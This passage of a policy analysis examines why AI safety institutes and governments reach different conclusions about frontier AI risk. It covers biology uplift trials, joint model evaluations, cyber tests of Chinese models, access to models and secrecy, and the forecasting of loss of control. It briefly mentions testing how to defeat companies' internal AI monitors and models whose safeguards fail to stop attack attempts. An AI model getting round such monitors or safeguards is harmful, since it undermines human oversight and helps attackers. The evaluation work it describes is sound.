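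A trial large enough to settle the question would be difficult to run. If the true success rate is 6.6% without a model and twice that with one, researchers would need about 640 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The actual trial had 153. Cyber testers can repeat an attack on a simulated network for a few hundred dollars, but biologists would have to supervise hundreds of novices for weeks. The models would be out of date by the time they finished, as those in the existing trial already are.

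### Why the same trial can support different conclusions

To judge how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, officials first have to choose a baseline. Hong and colleagues compared people who had models with people who had only the internet, which is a sensible way to measure what the models added. Someone deciding whether to release a new model might instead compare it with the open-weight models that attackers can already download. The uplift from the new model would then be smaller, even if novices were more capable than ever. A government that wants to know how much the danger has grown since 2022 would need the internet-only baseline.

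The attacker's skill matters just as much. The trial's participants had minimal laboratory experience, so its result can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who might need no help with routine work but benefit from an AI system that does specialised analysis. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, and what this means for attempts to control access to them. Rebuilding these tools is a different route to harm from using a chatbot to teach a beginner, and a government worried about experts would learn more from this study than from another trial with novices.

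In a study published the same day, AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the protection. Two officials could accept that finding and still disagree about releasing such a model if one expects attackers to have the skill to retrain it and the other doesn't.

The study could overstate or understate the risk of a real attack. The participants worked in a real laboratory, which a lone attacker might not have, and they didn't need to hide from the police. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined group could spend years and recruit someone with experience. It is also hard to estimate a model's effect on a whole attack from results on separate tasks. If an attack had five steps and a model made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would be about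 5.4 times as high (1.4⁵). If the group always failed at a step where the model gave no help, the overall chance wouldn't rise.

Finally, officials differ in how much weight they give a rare catastrophe. Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills ten million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. If the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4 applied to the whole attack, models would add 40 expected deaths a year. Across the trial's range, the effect would run from 26 fewer expected deaths a year (at 0.74) to 162 more (at 2.62).

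An emergency planner using the UK's likelihood scale would give the attack a score of 1 in all three cases, because the chance remains far below 0.2%. A regulator guarding against the worst plausible result might use the upper figure and demand strong safeguards. A scientist might say that the trial found no reliable effect. All three would be reading the trial correctly, so none could persuade the others by repeating its results.

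### Evidence as a cause of agreement

Shared evidence has helped officials agree about cyberattacks, but governments have also agreed about biological weapons without much evidence. The United States, China, Britain and the EU all list biological weapons among the dangers of AI, although there is no public record of a major biological attack that depended on AI. The possible number of deaths is enough to put the risk on the list. It is much harder to agree on how likely such an attack is, and the governments have mostly avoided that question in public.

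Officials can check their expectations about cyberattacks against what happens. If the NCSC predicts a rise in attacks and none comes, critics will notice within months. A government could be wrong about biological weapons for decades, because both a very small risk and a moderately small one would usually produce no attacks. If the chance of an attack were 0.1% a year, there would be a 97% chance of thirty years without one. If it were 1% a year, that chance would still be 74%, so thirty years without an attack would do little to show which estimate was right.

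The two risks differ in more than the evidence for them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of evidence. The British cyber agencies also work closely together, and they can all recommend security updates, which cost little compared with the attacks they prevent. The agencies can therefore agree on advice more easily, even when they disagree about the size of the threat. In biology, the remedies include withholding models or research tools from scientists who have good uses for them, so an official who thinks AI gives attackers little help has more reason to object.

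## What happens when several institutes test the same models

When two institutes test the same AI model and get different results, the difference must come from the tests, the people who ran and described them, or chance. Such comparisons are the closest thing to an experiment on why official assessments disagree, and the institutes have deliberately run several since 2024.

### Three joint exercises

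In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes compared their scores for Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same set of school mathematics problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports first scores of 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The staff then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software identified the final answer in the text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. With those problems fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

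On a reading comprehension test, the scores ranged from 73.3 for the UK to 82.7 for the US, and this time the difference wasn't due to a mistake. The American staff had asked the model to reason step by step and had tuned their instructions, while the British staff had used basic ones. Both institutes gave margins of error below half a point, but those margins don't cover the choice of instructions, which probably accounted for most of the difference.

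The second exercise tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety in every language was within about 10–15 percentage points of English. But the AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The choice of grader could therefore affect the results about as much as the choice of language.

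Human graders can also reach different conclusions for good reasons. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers and found that some prompts meant to test for copyright violations didn't do so under Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, for example, expired there in 2016.

This exercise was less independent than its list of participants suggests. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages and built the scoring tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Only Australia and Japan ran tests of their own, in Mandarin and Japanese.

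The third exercise tested AI agents, and part of it came closer to a controlled experiment. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British, EU and Australian bodies gave two open models two sets of hacking challenges, then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Harder set of challenges | Largest effect: one model fell from about 68% to about 11% |
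| More randomness in the model's choice of words | One model did worse, the other didn't |
| Different instructions | No significant effect |
| One software tool fewer | Small at most, because the models found ways round it |
| Token limit of 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost none |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | Little gain in precision |

The small effects are reassuring, but the two models were weak, and stronger ones may make better use of a large budget. The institutes also found faults in the tests. One task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which made 4 of 10 attempts fail. On the easier set, a keyword search found signs of a fault in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Faults that affect one model more than another can distort a comparison even if both face the same tasks.

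Another part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. AI graders disagreed with people on 15–41% of these tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Agents were harder to judge than chatbots, partly because an agent can begin a harmful task and then stop to ask a question. People usually counted that as a failure, while some AI graders counted it as a pass.

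### How to calculate "months behind"

When the institutes test Chinese models, they often report how many months the models are behind the best closed models, most of which are American. UK AISI finds the closed model with the most similar score and counts the months between the two release dates. For example, an open-weight model released in June that performs like a closed model released in February is four months behind.

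CAISI uses a statistical method from school testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that model *i* completes task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, plots each model's ability against its release date, and draws one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

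CAISI's charts show ability in points, and every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its spring 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave the model 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

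Converting such a gap into months can mislead, because the answer depends on how fast the leaders are improving. An open-weight model that is 400 points behind would be eight months behind if the leaders gain 50 points a month, but only four months behind if they gain 100, even though the difference in ability is the same.

This affects how to read the recent fall in the lag on cyber tasks, which UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised this as a shrinking gap. The gap did shrink when measured in time, but closed models were improving rapidly during the same period. The matching method also leaves out any progress made after the release of the closed model that the open model matches. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps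 UK AISI had ever measured, and the lag would have been the same without those jumps.

### The tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

UK AISI and CAISI both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The American results for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Most similar closed model | Months behind |
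|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects, including cyber | GPT-5 | 8 |

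The British and American institutes agree about GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, even though they used different tasks and different ways to compare models. UK AISI's own results on short tasks and on a simulated network are further apart than the two institutes' results. On the network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or was bad at following a long plan. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

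UK AISI's summary slightly understates how far DeepSeek lags. It gives a lag of 4–7 months for both models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't among the best closed models for cyberattacks even then.

CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek is longer partly because it covers more than cyberattacks. DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% to its 78% on rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI weighted each subject equally, so a different list of subjects would have produced a different lag.

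DeepSeek's own results were more flattering. On the benchmarks it chose to publish, its model looked about as capable as American models that were two months old, according to CAISI. CAISI had committed to a list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them weren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't easily have trained its model on their answers. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, which more modestly put the model 3 to 6 months behind.

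Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how much scoring rules can matter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came third in Z.ai's tests on ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. But Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that the company gave the model credit for anything it achieved in any of three runs. If a model has a 30% chance of reaching a milestone in one run, it has about a 66% chance of reaching it at least once in three independent runs (1 − 0.7³). A score calculated this way can't be compared directly with one from a single run.

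### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They concluded that K3 was significantly worse at cyberattacks than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2.

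K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The American models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none.

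On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had succeeded in six and seven. Because K3 had only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

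The institutes didn't estimate how many months K3 was behind. K3's 17 steps are just above the 16 that the runner-up to Mythos Preview averaged in April, so by UK AISI's matching method, K3 was more than three months behind on this network.

The size of the ExploitBench gap depends heavily on which American models are in the comparison. The institutes compared K3 with "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" but didn't name them in the text. K3 was 44 points behind the average of those models. Two weeks earlier, in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Opus 4.8 at 38.1% on the same benchmark. Against those scores, K3 would be 25 points behind Mythos Preview and only 6 behind Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. The comparisons with the earlier scores are approximate because the set-up may have changed. GLM-5.2's own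 score rose from 21.4% to 24% between the two publications, and the institutes gave no reason.

The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. That is the right way to compare the models' capabilities. But a criminal would normally have to use the public versions with the filters on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so it might be more useful to that criminal.

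### Did the token limit hold K3 back?

UK AISI and CAISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. A critic in an online discussion of the results argued that K3 uses unusually many tokens and probably reached the limit before achieving its best result. The critic added that UK AISI counts text the model has already read, so its 100 million tokens equal only about 5 million in other tests.

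The second point is plausible. An agent usually rereads the record of its work before each action, so most of its tokens are repeats. In some of its own tests, CAISI counts output tokens in full and new input tokens at 23%, then adds 2% of all input tokens. Suppose an attempt uses 1 million output tokens and 99 million input tokens, of which 2 million are new. Under CAISI's formula, these 100 million tokens count as about 3.4 million (1 + 0.23 × 2 + 0.02 × 99). Two institutes could therefore announce very different token budgets but allow a model nearly the same amount of work.

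But a model that runs out of tokens may have failed for another reason. In the third joint exercise, one model ran out in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder challenges, and doubling its token limit barely helped. Seah and colleagues concluded that it was wasting its tokens on plans that didn't work.

UK AISI's paper on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek partly addresses this criticism. The institute acknowledged that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models, because its staff hadn't tried to get the best performance from each one. It also repeated the short tasks with 50 million tokens each instead of 2.5 million, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before. This is good evidence against the criticism for those two models on short tasks.

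It doesn't settle the matter for K3 on the network, where earlier models had kept improving as their budgets grew, so the critic could be right that 17 steps is too low. The token limit is a much weaker explanation for K3's ExploitBench score, since CAISI had limited GLM-5.2 to 300 messages per task on that benchmark rather than limiting its tokens.

Institutes also have a reason to compare models at equal cost instead of equal token limits. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each DeepSeek attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. Extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but a comparison at equal token limits doesn't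 measure how much an attacker could gain from them.

### What Lutnick and others made of the results

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the K3 assessment as proof of American leadership. He wrote that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", which is accurate for the cyber tests. He added that the United States continues to lead in frontier AI because it has "the greatest innovators and technologists the world has ever seen". A test of hacking skills can't show which country leads in AI as a whole or why it leads.

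Other tests published that month gave different results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Arena, an evaluation company, ranked K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. The day after K3's release, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called its first-place ranking "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Lutnick and Sacks drew opposite conclusions about K3 within a week, but they were also looking at different tests.

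Lutnick's post left out most of what made the assessment worrying. He called it CAISI's report, without mentioning the British co-authors or the word "preliminary" in its title. He also omitted that K3 had completed a simulated attack, that its safeguards hadn't stopped it, and that anyone would soon be able to download the model. Lutnick celebrated the lag behind closed models as a lead, while UK AISI treats it as a short time for defenders to prepare.

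Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, used the same assessment to make the opposite case. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) quoted the assessment's finding about K3's safeguards and asked how the department would prevent Chinese models from causing cyber incidents. He didn't mention that K3 had done much worse than American models. Press headlines were just as selective. The Decoder's was about the wide margin between K3 and the American models, while TechInformed's, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, was about K3's one success.

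Lutnick had done something similar in October 2025. After CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models, he wrote that DeepSeek "lags far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*). The first statement is about test scores, but the second is advice about whose AI to buy, which better scores for DeepSeek wouldn't necessarily have changed.

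### How much was method and how much was presentation

The table gives the main source of each gap.

| Gap | Size | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's mathematics scores | 6.5 points, then 1.6 after corrections | Method: about three-quarters came from answer-reading software and length limits |
| Llama's reading scores | 9.4 points | Method: different instructions |
| GLM-5.2's lag in cyber tests | 4 months or almost 7 | Method: short tasks or a long attack |
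| DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag | 2 months or 8 | Both: DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish |
| Views of Kimi K3's cyber results | No difference in the scores | Presentation: which results to mention |

K3's 44-point deficit on ExploitBench is harder to split between test design and ability. Against Mythos Preview, the deficit would have been about 25 points, so over 40% of it may depend on which American models were compared or on changes in the set-up. The rest is probably a real difference in ability, since K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack and also trailed on the simulated network.

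The British and American testers published a single set of conclusions about K3 and had already agreed about GLM-5.2's performance on short cyber tasks. Their governments differ about AI far more than the testers do, so the testers' measurements are unlikely to be the main cause of the governments' disagreement.

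## Secrecy, access to models and the effect of shared evidence

The British and American institutes could compare their results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 because both had the models. Officials often lack such shared evidence. The developers of closed models choose who tests them before release, and governments keep much of what they know about attackers secret. Two officials may therefore disagree because one has seen something the other hasn't. If that is the main cause, the disagreement should mostly disappear once both see the same evidence.

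### Who sees what

| Evidence | Who usually sees it first | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased closed models | The developer, then some government testers and chosen partners | Some test results, often after release |
| Company data, such as internal monitoring | The developer, and a few evaluators under agreement | Developers' own reports, redacted reviews |
| Intelligence on attackers | Agencies, ministers, close allies | Short assessments without the sources |
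| Incident reports | The developer or victim, then whoever they tell | Whatever one of them discloses |
| Open-weight models, published research | Anyone | All of it |

Hardly any official has all the evidence. An intelligence analyst may know which criminals want to attack hospitals but not what next month's model can do, while a tester may know what the model can do but not who wants to attack.

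Access to company data is especially uneven. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute published early lessons from trying to defeat the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. Few other governments could attempt this kind of testing. Even evaluators with good access can't always publish what they learn. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's findings.

Incidents are the easiest evidence to share, provided those involved are willing to disclose them. When UK AISI disclosed the August incident in its own cyber tests, it called the incident a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The disclosure embarrassed the institute but gave officials elsewhere a case to study.

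In October, President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Clayton, who leads the task force, also heads the intelligence agencies, so the reports could make American officials much better informed without being shared with anyone else.

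### How an institute gets a model before release

The UK AI Security Institute's access to models rests on agreements rather than law. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute can't compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would require legislation.

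The American centre, CAISI, works in much the same way. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none.

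Voluntary cooperation is harder to refuse when the government asking for it can also restrict sales. The export controls of June 2026 effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 release to government-vetted partners at officials' request. A White House official said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". That may be formally correct, but a company that has just seen a rival's models taken off the market has a strong reason to agree to such requests.

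UK AISI lost its early access in September because of the same pressure. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and justified the policy by saying "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model.

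The administration reversed the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work. The interruption showed that British access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. A British law could require developers to share a model before selling it in Britain, but it would be much less useful if the US government had forbidden the transfer.

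Most countries have no such agreements. They can test open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones, and read what developers and institutes with more access publish. The institutes' first two joint exercises used open-weight models, which any member could run. Test software is also easy to share, and several national institutes use UK AISI's free tool, Inspect. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a public set of tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

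Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a government that tests only open models learns about a new hacking ability around half a year late. That may still be soon enough to prepare for criminals who rely on the same open models, but it doesn't help against an accident inside a developer's laboratory or a state that has stolen the newest model.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the most sensitive American tests into a classified process. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop secret benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. The order lists the Commerce Department,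 acting through NIST, among the bodies to be consulted on the whole process, but doesn't mention CAISI.

The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- It can work with the government to choose those partners.

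The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which could be much earlier than the public release that press accounts usually cite. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also rules out using this provision to create a compulsory licence for new models.

The White House kept its framework for evaluating AI models secret. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting on 4 August to review the draft, and that only participating companies would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government produced 132 pages, but nearly everything of interest was blacked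 out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

The government has sensible reasons to classify some of this. The NSA may want to test models against weaknesses in real government systems, and publishing those tests would reveal the weaknesses to attackers. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model on the answers. Neither reason obviously applies to procedural details such as how long a review takes or how a company can challenge the result.

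### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

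Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Asked about this, a White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had helped businesses avoid security flaws in DeepSeek's models by exposing them publicly. He also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order itself lets the director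 decide which models are covered, and leaves sharing to the agencies that run the process.

CAISI resumed publishing within three weeks of the letter. It completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 came after that model's release in August. The centre has since published guidance on incidents during training and its draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until February 2027.

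These dates don't fit the stated reason well. If officials had wanted silence until they had implemented the order, CAISI would have published nothing before the framework was due on 1 August. The worry about helping attackers doesn't fully explain the dates either, because CAISI published the finding about Kimi K3's weak safeguards days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. A ban limited to closed American models would fit the dates better.

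### Reports about Chinese models only

Every assessment of a particular model that NIST lists since June 2026 covers a Chinese one, but this pattern began before the halt. CAISI's earlier reports covered DeepSeek's models in 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. The last separate American report on an American model seems to date from the end of 2024, when the institute still had its old name and tested OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart. So the halt may have prevented new reports on American models, but it didn't end a regular series of them.

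This selection could arise without any deliberate attempt to make American models look good. CAISI's remit includes assessing rivals' systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and publish test results, while testing an unreleased closed model depends on an agreement that may protect trade secrets. The White House's review also applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), while CAISI is responsible for unclassified evaluations. Under that division of work, most American models would be evaluated in secret, while results for Chinese ones would be made public.

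American open-weight models could help distinguish between the explanations. If confidentiality is the main obstacle, CAISI could publish an assessment of a Meta or Nvidia open-weight model as easily as it did for GLM-5.2, but no American open-weight model is on the list so far.

American models appear in these reports mostly as the standard that Chinese models fail to reach, so someone who read only the American reports would probably conclude that unsafe AI is mainly a Chinese problem. Readers of the Kimi K3 assessment can't compare K3's safeguards with those of the American models, because UK AISI and CAISI had switched the American models' safeguards off. The GLM-5.2 assessment does include some comparisons, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' do.

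British publications make up for some of this secrecy. UK AISI has published detailed results for American models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks. Americans who want a government assessment of American models therefore often have to rely on British results. The September request made this reliance look fragile, because a longer ban would have removed the main public check on the secret tests.

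### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Another dispute over restricted evidence began in early December. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets, and had told the US government. The NSA then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

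The companies responded on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for the testing framework. Once someone publishes a way to break a code, attackers can use it immediately, while replacing the code in millions of devices may take years. It therefore makes sense to first tell the people who can repair the systems. But banks and governments worldwide use the same codes, and those outside the arrangement can't judge how exposed they are. A risk register could give the wrong likelihood for a major cyberattack because its authors don't know about the weakness.

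In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She warned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy can give defenders time to make repairs, but pausing research might leave them knowing less when someone else finds the same weakness.

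### One report for many governments

Governments have also commissioned a shared, public summary of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The series grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, and DSIT published the 2026 edition in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the more than 100 experts who worked on it.

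More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU, backed the report and nominated experts to an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what went in. The report makes no policy recommendations. A government could therefore support it without accepting every sentence or promising to do anything.

The United States supported the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, but not the second. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed this to TIME, which reported that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The administration was withdrawing from other international bodies at the time, so its refusal doesn't show that it disputed the evidence. American academics still contributed to the second edition.

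The contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually. People with such different views could work on the same report partly because it describes disagreement instead of resolving it. For example, the report acknowledges that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is.

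The governments that backed the report continued to treat that risk differently. The EU's Code of Practice and China's framework already covered it, while Britain's risk register, published five months later, almost certainly doesn't. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that governments disagree because they lack common information. A summary of public research can't replace the classified and commercial evidence that officials don't share, and some of these documents were older than the report.

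### What happened when opponents compared their reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct test in spring 2023. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were experts in the field who were worried about AI, and the other eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). They discussed one another's arguments and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse) by 2100.

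| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. Both groups then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer to such a question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

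An invented example shows how a dramatic finding can have such a small expected effect. Suppose the concerned group thinks a positive result has a 50% chance. A positive result would raise its estimate of catastrophe to 22%, and a negative one would lower it to 18%. The sceptics give a positive result a 10% chance, and would move to 1% or 0.02%. The gap would then be 21 points after a positive result and about 18 after a negative one. If the true chance of a positive result is 30%, midway between the two forecasts, the expected gap is

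0.3 × 21 + 0.7 × 17.98 ≈ 18.9 points,

compared with 19.9 now. The alarming result would make the two groups disagree more, even though both became more worried.

The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects within a thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. They put the chance at 40% and 30%. Much of their dispute was about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong, which can't be settled by testing today's models.

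The study is a limited guide to governments. It had only 22 participants, none of whom was there to represent a ministry, and the AI agents of early 2023 were very weak. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 might have moved the sceptics more than any argument did. Still, the participants had far more time to discuss the question than most officials get, and they were trying to understand each other.

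The 2026 expert survey by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech can help a government decide which sectors to protect first, but experts can agree that finance is vulnerable and still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In the smaller Australian survey by Good Ancestors, experts used the same definitions and scenarios but gave very different odds for loss of control.

### How much disagreement information could remove

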